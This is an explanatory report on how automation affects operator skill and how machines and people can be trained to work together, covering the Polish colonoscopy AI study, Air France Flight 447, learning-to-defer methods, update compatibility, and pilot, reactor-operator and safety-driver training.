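The two teams agree that experienced pilots can still fly by hand but disagree about how much recent practice matters. Casner and colleagues found no link between practice and flying errors, but they had only 16 pilots, nearly all of whom practised little. They also counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the licence limit in Haslbeck's work is stricter. Casner's measurements would therefore miss a slight loss of precision that would appear in Haslbeck's. Casner's pilots also volunteered, and volunteers may be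 more confident of their flying, whereas Haslbeck's airline rostered its pilots to take part.

Pilots can misjudge their own skill. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five was below the standard for a US airline licence.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

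In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination, and in most trials doctors find more adenomas with it.

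Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how the same doctors perform when the software is off. Four centres in Poland introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether it was on. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations to give doctors time to get used to the software.

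Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. They carried out 1,443 unassisted examinations in the two periods.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unassisted, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| Assisted, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

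The unassisted detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true fall could be small or very large. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

The confidence interval allows for chance but not for anything else that changed between autumn and winter. The study had no comparison centre without the software, so the researchers could not measure such changes separately. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, for instance, and the four centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might withdraw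 the camera faster and miss more adenomas, but the researchers had no data on withdrawal time. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex do not capture.

The rate also fell unevenly, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop could easily be due to chance. Rates fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest. Budzyń and colleagues point to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the best centres' rates fell most, but not why the rate fell across all four centres together.

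Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors may have influenced the findings, so it is too early to say that AI alone is deskilling doctors. A study by Okumura and colleagues also reached a contrary result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that study a reassuring signal about the same kind of software. A single before-and-after comparison is not enough to outweigh that result.

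Even if the software did cause the fall, skill decay is unlikely to be the reason. The doctors still got plenty of practice, working unassisted in 47 percent of their examinations in the second period, and three months is a short time in a career of 28 years. A lapse of effort or attention is a better explanation. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suggest that doctors become less motivated and focused, although they did not measure either. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they used such software. It would be worth checking whether that habit persists on days when the software is off.

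The cause also affects how to read the trials that favour the software. In the second period, assisted examinations beat unassisted ones by 2.9 points. This advantage would be real if the patients had changed, but if exposure to the software had lowered the unassisted rate, much of it would only reflect that drop, since assisted doctors were still 3.1 points below the original rate. To separate the effect of the software from that of the season, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for one period with the software and one without it, in random order.

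### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. The one at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

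In *Stirring the Pot*, Haslbeck and colleagues list the accident among those that revealed poor manual flying "due to a lack of recent practice and training". The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they had never been taught these skills rather than lost them. Flying approaches by hand would not have taught them to fly by hand at high altitude, because an aircraft responds differently to its controls in thin air.

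Skill decay may still have contributed to the Flight 447 crew's failure to recognise the stall, since every pilot learns about stalls early on. When Casner and colleagues blocked the airspeed sensors of their simulated 747, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, so experienced pilots can easily get into this kind of trouble. But 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, whereas the pilot of Flight 447 mostly kept pulling back.

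Unlike the crew of Flight 447, Casner's pilots knew they were in an experiment and had already dealt with two faulty instruments. According to the BEA, surprise played a major role in the first moments of the emergency. Surprise can stop people from using skills they still have, so a planned test of those skills may not reveal the danger.

The displays made recovery harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, as if he had done the wrong thing. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared, and at times directed him to raise the nose. A well-practised crew would have faced the same misleading signals.

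The crew's lack of training for this situation is therefore better documented than any decline in their skills. Nobody had tested the co-pilots on it earlier in their careers, so there is no earlier record to compare with. Surprise and the displays help explain why the crew did not recover from the first mistake. If Air France had responded only by having its pilots fly more landings by hand, they would still have been unprepared for a loss of airspeed readings at 35,000 feet.

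## How should the machine be trained to work with its operators?

The crew of Flight 447 had never practised the situation they met, and a machine that learns from data can have the same kind of gap in its training. If the examples engineers choose for it include no drowsy drivers or botched takeovers, its training does not prepare it for them.

### Training data as a specification

An ordinary software component has a written specification of what it must do with each kind of input. According to the National Academies, the specification for a learned component is its set of training examples. Engineers cannot write a rule that lets the motorway car recognise a motorcycle at dusk, so they supply labelled images of motorcycles at dusk.

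This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and distance reading. Engineers have to assume that an input between two examples will get a response between theirs. They also have to look for accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear.

Training usually minimises the average error, so a component can do badly on rare cases if this helps it on common ones. If one example in 1,000 shows a takeover, a component that mishandles every takeover can still handle 99.9 percent of examples correctly. The National Academies therefore describe an approach in which designers divide the operational domain into a catalogue of scenarios, decide how much data each scenario needs, and require lower error rates where mistakes would do more harm.

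When a person shares the task, the catalogue has to include that person's behaviour. For the motorway car, it might contain the following:

| What the data should cover | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator actions | A driver rests a hand on the wheel | The car mistakes the touch for a takeover and switches off |
| Late interventions | A driver takes the wheel 12 seconds after the request | The car leaves too little room to stop |
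| Mistaken interventions | A driver brakes hard for a shadow | The car copies the braking as if it were correct |
| Handovers | The car and the driver both steer for a second | The car resists the driver's steering |
| The operator's beliefs | A driver thinks the system is on when it is off | The car gives no warning, because it assumes the driver knows |

A test fleet is a poor source of such examples because a car trained on professional test drivers would rely on far quicker help than an owner can give. A log of interventions also doesn't show which ones were right, so somebody has to review and label each scene. If engineers delete the late responses as bad data, they lose the cases they need to judge whether a warning is long enough.

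### Collecting data on what operators believe

A user model is a component that estimates what a person knows, intends or is about to do. The National Academies consider the data for training one especially hard to collect, and propose collecting it in rounds. In the first round, participants use a system that a hidden person operates (a Wizard of Oz study) and say what they are thinking as they go. Annotators then label the recordings with their best guesses about what each participant knew at each moment. Engineers use this data to build an early version of the system, and its users supply the data for the next round.

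Designers also write scenarios in which the user misunderstands the system. A driver might believe that the car will take the motorway exit by itself, or that touching the wheel has switched off the automated driving. Such a scenario provides training data and exposes a fault in the design. The National Academies want designers to use these misunderstandings to change how the system and the user interact, so that users understand the system well enough to make correct decisions.

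The labels are the weak part of this plan, since an annotator can misjudge what a participant believed. Pausing the simulation to ask participants what they believe, as researchers do to measure situation awareness, would provide a check. Thinking aloud also keeps people alert, so these sessions will contain few drowsy or absent-minded drivers, whom it is most important for the car to recognise. And a participant who first used the system an hour ago may have different beliefs about it from someone who has owned the car for six months.

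### When to pass a case to a person

A machine can use what it has learned about people to decide when to involve them. Deferral means passing a case to a human instead of deciding it. Early methods charged a fixed cost for every case the machine declined, whoever received it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the fixed cost with the human's own expected loss, where a loss is a number that measures how bad a decision is. Training then tries to make this total as small as possible:

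*L* = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × *ℓ*(*h*(*x*), *y*) + *r*(*x*) × *ℓ*(*m*, *y*)]

Here *x* is a case, *y* is the right answer, *h*(*x*) is the machine's answer and *m* is the human's. The rule *r*(*x*) equals 1 if the machine passes the case to the human and 0 if it keeps the case, *ℓ* is the loss from an answer, and E is the average over all cases. The total is the machine's expected loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's expected loss on the cases it passes on.

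If every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, the best rule is to defer whenever

P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* = *k* | *x*),

where the maximum is over all possible answers *k*. The machine should pass on a case when the human is at least as likely to be right about it as the machine's best answer.

Suppose a delivery robot has to judge whether it is safe to cross a road, and can ask a remote operator. Of 1,000 crossings, 800 are ordinary and 200 are unusual, perhaps because of roadworks. The robot misjudges 1 percent of the ordinary crossings and 20 percent of the unusual ones. The operator, who sees only a video image, misjudges 3 percent of the ordinary crossings and 5 percent of the unusual ones.

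| Who decides | Errors at ordinary crossings | Errors at unusual crossings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot always | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Operator always | 24 | 10 | 34 |
| Robot at ordinary crossings, operator at unusual ones | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Asking for help also takes time. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) accounts for this by having the machine defer only if its expected loss exceeds the human's by a set threshold. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the robot would still hand the unusual crossings to the operator, whose advantage there is 15 points.

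Training the robot first and adding the deferral rule afterwards can waste the robot's abilities, as Mozannar and Sontag show. In their example, the data contain a large group of cases that the human always gets right and a smaller group. A simple model trained on both groups classifies neither well. If engineers train the model and the rule together, the model can specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the human. This gives the best joint result, but the machine is then incompetent at most of the task when the human is absent. A car or robot that has to reach a safe state alone therefore cannot leave the functions it needs for stopping to the human.

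### Tired and busy operators

The deferral rule depends on the engineers' earlier estimate of the human's accuracy. Suppose the remote operator tires and misjudges 25 percent of the unusual crossings. The same rule then leads to 8 + 50 = 58 errors, ten more than if the robot had never asked.

Changes this large can happen. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that accounts for how far a work session has progressed and whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on small photographs that people had labelled, and picked three people whose accuracy had drifted.

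| Person | Accuracy with a fixed rule | Accuracy with an adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |

In these tests, a simulated person followed each annotator's accuracy curve. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' 200 real answers instead, the gains were similar (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), although chance could explain the smallest. But they had derived the accuracy curves from those same answers, so the replay doesn't show whether the annotators would tire the same way on another day.

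The adaptive rule worked mainly because it had learned in advance when each person would tire. Without any feedback on the person's answers, it lost at most 0.36 points. When one annotator's simulated accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for a while, feedback added 0.58 points. The method therefore looks more useful for the predictable decline at the end of a shift than for an operator who slept badly. The system also receives the person's answers only on cases it passes on, so if it stops asking a tired operator, it cannot tell when that operator has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring to the operator to check. In a safety-critical system, practice cases with known answers would be safer for this than real ones.

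Deferring cases to an operator can itself cause fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a person whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled. In one version, accuracy starts at 90 percent, rises to 100 as the person warms up, then falls towards 70. Because each deferred case affects the person's later accuracy, the software has to plan ahead and may save the operator for harder cases. It also keeps the person's share of the work between a lower and an upper limit.

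However, the simulation assumes that cases the machine handles do not tire the person, and the experiments on vigilance give reason to doubt this. A rule that protects operators by sending them very few cases could leave them inattentive and, over the years, out of practice. The lower limit on the person's workload could help, but somebody would have to set it from measurements of real operators.

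An operator's time is limited too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the burden of a deferral therefore depends on the current state of the system. A question that is a small burden on a quiet afternoon is a much larger one when 30 others are waiting, as they were during the San Francisco power cut. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most research on deferral considers one model and one human and learns the rule in advance from stored data. Workload limits are a recent addition. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) goes further by letting both the accuracy and the availability of several experts change while the system runs.

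When the operator's time is limited, the machine should refer the cases where the operator helps most, which may not be the ones where the machine is least sure. Suppose that in fog a robot misjudges 30 percent of crossings and its operator, looking at the same image, misjudges 28 percent. Asking the operator about 100 foggy crossings then prevents two errors. Suppose also that asking about 100 crossings with roadworks prevents 15, although the robot is more confident there. The robot should then ask about the roadworks first.

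People may also perform differently because the machine has deferred. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that the way a system presents deferred images significantly affects how well people classify them. Participants did better when they knew that the machine had deferred and worse when they saw its prediction, although the paper says this pattern is unlikely to hold everywhere. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomised clinicians to receive AI predictions on every case or only on selected ones. Withholding predictions partly offset the harm from inaccurate AI, but clinicians who learned that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors (missing something that is present), perhaps because they took the abstention as reassurance. Past records of unaided work are therefore a poor guide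 to *m* in the formula, and engineers have to measure it on deferred cases, presented as the operator will see them.

### Calibration and the edge of the domain

To apply the deferral rule, the machine also needs a trustworthy estimate of its own chance of being right. The National Academies call such estimates well calibrated if events that the machine gives a probability *p* happen with frequency *p*. If a car predicts with 99 percent probability that a pedestrian will go next to one of a set of places, the pedestrian should end up in one of them 99 times out of 100.

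Calibration on average is not enough for deferral. The delivery robot is right at 952 of its 1,000 crossings, so if it reported 95.2 percent confidence at every crossing, it would be perfectly calibrated overall. But the operator is right 97 percent of the time at ordinary crossings and 95 percent at unusual ones, so the deferral rule would give the ordinary crossings to the operator and leave the unusual ones to the robot. The operator would then make 24 errors and the robot 40, for a total of 64, which is more than either would make alone. This is a good reason to check calibration separately in each scenario, as the National Academies recommend.

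Recalibrating a model takes comparatively little data, but the data must resemble what the machine encounters in use. When a car predicts another vehicle's path, the outcome is clear within seconds, so engineers can let the car adjust its confidence as it drives. Requests to the driver are rare, so the car gets far less data for checking its predictions about whether the driver will respond.

The machine's confidence is also unreliable when the input is unlike anything in the training data, so the machine needs a detector for the edge of its operational domain. For a car limited to motorways in daylight and good weather, the detector might combine satellite positioning with a camera that checks for darkness and fog. Engineers train the detector on examples from inside the domain and just outside it. A detector that relies on machine learning will also make errors.

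Designers must choose how sensitive to make the detector. Suppose that a car checks once a minute whether it has left its domain, and that it has done so in one minute out of 1,000. A detector that catches 99 percent of these departures and raises false alarms in 1 percent of the other minutes would issue about ten false requests for every genuine one. The driver would get a needless request roughly every 100 minutes and might reasonably learn to ignore the requests.

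New things also turn up inside the domain, such as a kind of vehicle that didn't exist when engineers collected the data. A novelty detector compares each input with the known types. Training data for it is hard to collect, because engineers will usually add anything they can collect to the known types. They can hold some types back for testing, but the test is informative only if future novelties resemble those types, and nobody can check that before the system is in use. The detector may also lack the features it needs. For example, a network doesn't need to represent whether a vehicle is upside down to tell cars from lorries, so it may not learn to.

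A machine that is uncertain doesn't always need a person's help. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that the car slow down and move closer, which may let its camera recognise the object. Uber's test car in Tempe could have slowed down when its classification of Elaine Herzberg kept changing, even without identifying her.

### Training with models of people

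Deferral suits decisions that one party can make alone. When a person and a machine act at the same time, as during a handover of control, the machine has to anticipate what the person will do. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a machine needs examples of human behavior to learn this.

Software has beaten experts at Go and other games after practising against copies of itself, a method called self-play. Choosing moves as if the other player were perfect is safe in a competitive game, because a human mistake only helps the software, but it is dangerous in a cooperative game. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the software chooses a move worth 8 points if its partner responds perfectly. The human responds differently, and the pair gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

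They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many onion soups as they can. They trained a model to imitate human players, using about 16 recorded games between people in each of five kitchens. Some agents practised with this model and others with copies of themselves. Finally, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best self-trained agents in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapted to their partner's habits.

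In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-trained agents acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction. They kept bumping into people who went the other way until those people gave up. Agents trained with the human model could lead or follow. An operator who has to fight a machine for control of a vehicle might recognise the problem, but wouldn't have time to learn by trial and error how the machine tends to act.

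The result has another possible explanation. The imitation model behaved more randomly than a self-trained agent, so its partners may have benefited from that variety instead of from anything specifically human. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training a single agent on many kitchens to see whether self-play would then do better.

Later work has moved towards more varied training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the imitation models with recordings of people and found that the models did not cover the full range of human play. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) replaced the single imitated player with a generative model that can produce many different partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) added adversarial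 training, which looks for partners that the agent handles badly, and had 40 people play six rounds each with different agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. It reports better coordination with new partners than earlier methods, even though those methods had trained on the five test kitchens and its own agents had not. This supports the idea that variety matters, whether or not the practice partners closely resemble people.

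These successors all used the same kitchen game, where a collision delays the players by a few seconds and both players are busy throughout, unlike a driver who has been watching a film for an hour. The equivalent for the motorway car would be to train it in simulation with drivers who respond after 1 second, after 20 seconds or not at all, and with some who grab the wheel and steer the wrong way. If every simulated driver responded in the average 2.7 seconds, the car could learn that late takeover requests are harmless. Trials with real drivers would still have to show that training with such varied drivers makes takeovers safer.

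### Is the most accurate machine the best partner?

Machines that advise people raise a related question, because a person will ignore some of the advice. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered someone who either accepts a recommendation or does the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *β* points, and doing the task alone costs an extra *λ* in effort. If the person is right with probability *a* when working alone, they should accept the recommendation whenever the machine's confidence is at least

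*a* − *λ* ÷ (1 + *β*).

For a person who is always right, with *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.5, the threshold is 75 percent. Below that, the person does the work, so whether the machine was right doesn't matter. A machine that is less accurate overall could therefore be a better partner if it was accurate and confident in more of the cases where the person relies on it.

The argument is sound, but the experiments give little support to the training method built on it. Bansal and colleagues compared training for team results with ordinary training for accuracy, using two kinds of model on six data sets, two of them artificial. Training for team results raised the expected team score, which it was designed to raise, in 10 of the 12 comparisons. It raised the score from counting right and wrong decisions in only three, all on artificial data, and lowered it in the other nine.

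The person in these experiments was also simulated, by a formula that followed the threshold exactly and never made a mistake. In one comparison on credit risk, the new method reduced the machine's accuracy from 73 to 48 percent, which does no harm if the person takes over every doubtful case. But real people sometimes follow wrong advice, as the pilots who shut down an engine did, and the less accurate machine could be much more dangerous with such a person.

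### Updates that break expectations

An operator learns through experience roughly when to trust a machine, but a software update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose system predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she still trusts its predictions for them.

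To test how updating an AI affects the people who use it, researchers paid online workers to judge whether objects were defective with the help of an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting its advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the right answer computed, for no gain or loss. The AI's errors followed a pattern, such as failing on all blue squares, which workers could learn from experience. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new errors, they did worse than workers who got no update.

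An update that makes an AI more accurate can leave the person using it worse off. Suppose someone knows exactly which 80 objects in 100 the AI gets right, accepts its advice on those, and earns $3.20. An update then corrects 15 of the 20 old errors but introduces ten new ones among the 80. The AI is now right 85 times, but a person who keeps accepting its advice on the same 80 objects gets 70 right answers and ten wrong ones, and earns $1.20.

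Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the old version got 80 cases right and the new version gets 70 of those right, compatibility is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5 percent. They then trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000 to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The models trained on 5,000 examples were better overall, but their compatibility with the earlier ones was only 40 to 76 percent.

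Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on cases the old version got right.

Here *λ* sets how much weight compatibility gets. Up to a point, engineers could make an update considerably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but beyond that they lost more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to individual users, since an error matters most to someone who relied on the machine in that situation. One version of the method improved the trade-off by 72 percent for one user but worsened it by 21 percent for another.

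For a car, the penalty should reflect what drivers rely on and how much harm a surprise could cause. Suppose an update lets the motorway car handle most roadworks but makes it request a takeover in tunnels, which it used to drive through. Drivers who have learned to relax in tunnels will respond late, and the old data on how quickly they take over will no longer apply. But refusing every such update would be wrong, because the old version may have handled those tunnels safely only by luck. If the manufacturer has good reason to change where the car needs help, it has to teach drivers the new limits before they meet them on the road.

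## How should operators be trained, alone and together with the machine?

Telling drivers about an update's new limits is only part of training them. They also have to use the car in ordinary traffic, notice when something is wrong, take over, and then drive by hand. A training-needs analysis identifies what people need to learn by comparing what a role requires with what they can already do.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, lets them design pilot training in this way. Under the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2006), an airline starts from a detailed analysis of the job, including how crew members work together. It then trains pilots until they are proficient instead of for a set number of hours. The same kind of analysis for the driver of the motorway car might look like this:

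| Part of the role | What the driver must be able to do | How to practise and test it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Switch the system on and off, and know which state it is in | Switch repeatedly in traffic, and say each time who is driving |
| The machine's limits | Predict where the car will ask for help or stop | Watch clips of roads and say what the car will do |
| Recognising failures | React to obvious signs, such as a violent jolt, without a request | Meet such signs without warning in a simulator |
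| Takeover | Look up, understand the traffic and take control in time | Receive unannounced requests while watching a film |
| The manual task | Drive safely in the conditions that the car hands back | Drive by hand in rain, roadworks and heavy traffic |

A leaflet may be enough to teach the car's limits, but a driver has to practise takeovers to get good at them.

Operators also need to know how the automation can mislead them. ACT ARC (2019), a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, uses the word "gotchas" for automation behaviours and circumstances that commonly lead to flight-path errors. In a car, for example, the automation might switch off silently when the driver's knee brushes the wheel. An instructor can demonstrate this safely before the driver meets it in traffic.

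The analysis should treat monitoring as a task in its own right. ACT ARC linked several accidents, including Air France Flight 447, to crews who missed a critical change in the flight path, and blamed inadequate monitoring procedures and poor training. An airline that focuses its training on the pilot at the controls leaves the other pilot unprepared for most of their work.

### Why a smaller role can need more training

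Training has to supply the practice that operators no longer get on the job. Suppose a driver used to change lanes in heavy traffic 2,000 times a year, and the motorway car reduces this to 100. The car may hand back control in heavy traffic, so the driver must still change lanes as well as before, but with a twentieth of the practice. The driver must also learn new skills, such as recognising a transition demand and taking the wheel of a moving car.

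Airline pilots have a similar problem. The experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues did not show how much practice pilots need to stay accurate, but if we assume ten landings a month, the short-haul pilots they tested would get enough at work. The long-haul pilots, who made only two or three, would need seven or eight more in a simulator.

People with a smaller role need less training if the machine no longer depends on them. A robotaxi passenger needs no driving practice, because the car has to reach a safe state without their help. People need more training when designers automate the routine work but keep them as the fallback.

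### Hand-flying and unexpected problems

The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives airlines non-binding advice on keeping pilots in practice. Every pilot should be able to fly by hand at any time, if necessary for a whole flight. Airlines should encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights when the weather, traffic and workload allow, sometimes for an entire departure or arrival. Pilots should also practise with different combinations of aids, such as the autopilot off and the automatic throttle on. Relief pilots on long flights should also get regular turns at the controls.

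The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, since a quota might push a pilot to fly by hand in bad conditions at the end of the month. But an airline that sets no minimum still needs to know whether encouraging pilots to fly by hand works. It could record how often each pilot does so and compare this with their accuracy in the simulator. The comparison would also provide the evidence needed to set a sensible quota.

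Pilots have practiced the standard approach with one failed engine so often that flying it well in a simulator may not show how they would handle other situations. The FAA therefore recommends unexpected scenarios, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. Its other suggested scenarios include a hydraulic failure, the loss of all engines, and recovery from an automation state the pilots did not intend.

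These scenarios test thinking as well as handling. According to the FAA, accident and incident reports show a pattern of pilots making manual-flying errors in abnormal events because their cognitive skills are weak. Casner's pilots had the same weakness. They could still steer but had trouble keeping track of the flight.

Evidence-based training applies this idea to the whole recurrent programme. An airline uses data from accidents, incidents and everyday flights to choose the situations its crews practise, and instructors coach the skills that a crew finds difficult. In Halldale's *Preparing Pilots for Pressure* (2026), Michael Varney, who helped devise the approach at Airbus, argues that many programmes have drifted towards assessment. Varney now runs a company that works with airlines and is promoting his own framework, so he has an interest in saying this. But his concern is plausible,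 because a pilot who expects a grade has a reason to hide a weakness that coaching could fix.

### Requalifying reactor operators

American rules set a minimum amount of practice for nuclear operators. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to normal duty.

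Operators also take back-to-back requalification programmes of up to 24 months each, with a written examination and an annual operating test. In the standard programme, they do some exercises every year, such as starting up the reactor and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They do others every two years, such as handling the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. They can use a simulator for exercises they cannot do on the real plant. A plant may replace the standard programme with an approved one based on an analysis of the job, and newer reactor rules in the eCFR require that approach.

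The NRC's *Licensed Operator Requalification Program and Licensed Operator Performance* (2024) tells inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission what to look for in the annual test:

| Part of the test | What inspectors expect |
|---|---|
| Individual tasks | At least five per operator, with at least 40 percent requiring an alternative path through the procedures |
| Simulator scenarios | At least two per operator |
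| Malfunctions | At least five per scenario, one of them after the crew has begun the emergency procedures |
| Critical tasks, which the crew must get right | At least two per scenario |
| Repetition | Less than half of the tasks and scenario events repeated from earlier weeks of the same testing cycle |

The NRC's *Evaluation Checklist for Facility Reference Material* asks plants to build a bank of at least 30 simulator scenarios to support this variety.

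Operators who fail receive more training and take another test, which must not contain exact copies of the original items. If more than 20 percent of a plant's operators or crews fail, the NRC treats this as a performance deficiency at the plant. At 50 percent, it may begin a fuller inspection of the training. These thresholds apply to the plant as a whole, and each operator must still pass.

The test gives good evidence that a crew can deal with faults in both the machine and the plant, but weaker evidence that they would notice a fault. This is because an operator expects something to go wrong during a simulator test, but may work months of night shifts in a real control room without a fault.

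### Preparing drivers of test vehicles

A safety driver in a self-driving test car mainly needs to practise taking over without a request from the car, since most takeovers in the records that de Winter and colleagues cite happened that way. A training course built around takeover requests would leave out these unprompted takeovers.

On a closed track, an instructor could make the car drift, turn late or fail to brake for a dummy, without telling the driver when. The pass mark should depend on how much distance is left when the driver recognises the failure. At 44 mph, the speed of Uber's car in Tempe, hard braking takes about 28 metres. A driver who needs one second to react covers another 20 metres, so they have to recognise the failure at least 48 metres from the dummy.

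Drivers also have to learn to intervene without waiting to see whether the car will respond correctly. At that speed, the car travels 20 metres every second they wait. An employer that criticises drivers for unnecessary interventions will teach them to wait, so it should count an early intervention as a success even if the car would have braked.

### Does practising failures help?

In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers took control one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. People therefore learn from a single takeover, but the comparison does not show whether a car owner would still be faster six months later.

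Practice with failures does not necessarily make people check the machine more. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people caught a larger share of failures when the software's reliability varied, but not when they saw more failures. Regular practice with instrument faults did not help Casner's pilots either, though that practice was probably limited to a few familiar faults.

These results suggest that instructors should vary the failure and its timing. A good trial would give two groups equal hours of practice, one with a few repeated faults and the other with many different ones. It would test both groups several months later on a fault that neither had seen.

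How often people need a refresher depends on how fast they forget. If people lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, as *Procedural skill retention and decay* found, a steady halving and a straight-line fall give these estimates:

| Time without practice | Gain left if it halves every 6.5 months | Gain left if it falls in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 81% | 85% |
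| 6 months | 53% | 54% |
| 12 months | 28% | 8% |
| 24 months | 8% | 0% |

By these estimates, operators would keep about four-fifths of the gain with a refresher every two months, but lose most of it with a yearly one. They would have to relearn an exercise on the two-year nuclear cycle almost from the beginning each time. Licensed operators probably remember much more than this, because they have years of experience, work regular shifts and review their emergency procedures. A plant can measure how much they remember by testing them at the start of a refresher, before that day's practice improves their performance.

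### Swapping roles with a robot

In all of this training, the person adapts to a machine that stays the same, whereas cross-training lets both adapt. Human teams already cross-train by swapping jobs for a while, so that each member learns what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-robot cross-training*, tried the method with a person and a robot on a task where the person places screws and the robot drills them.

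The robot's software stores the probability of each action the person might take next and a score for each of the robot's own possible actions. During the normal phase, the person places screws, the robot drills, and the software updates the probabilities by counting what the person does. Suppose it starts by treating "place another screw" and "wait" as equally likely, and counts this guess as one observation of each. If the person then places another screw three times in a row, the probability of that action rises from 50 percent to (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 3), or 80 percent.

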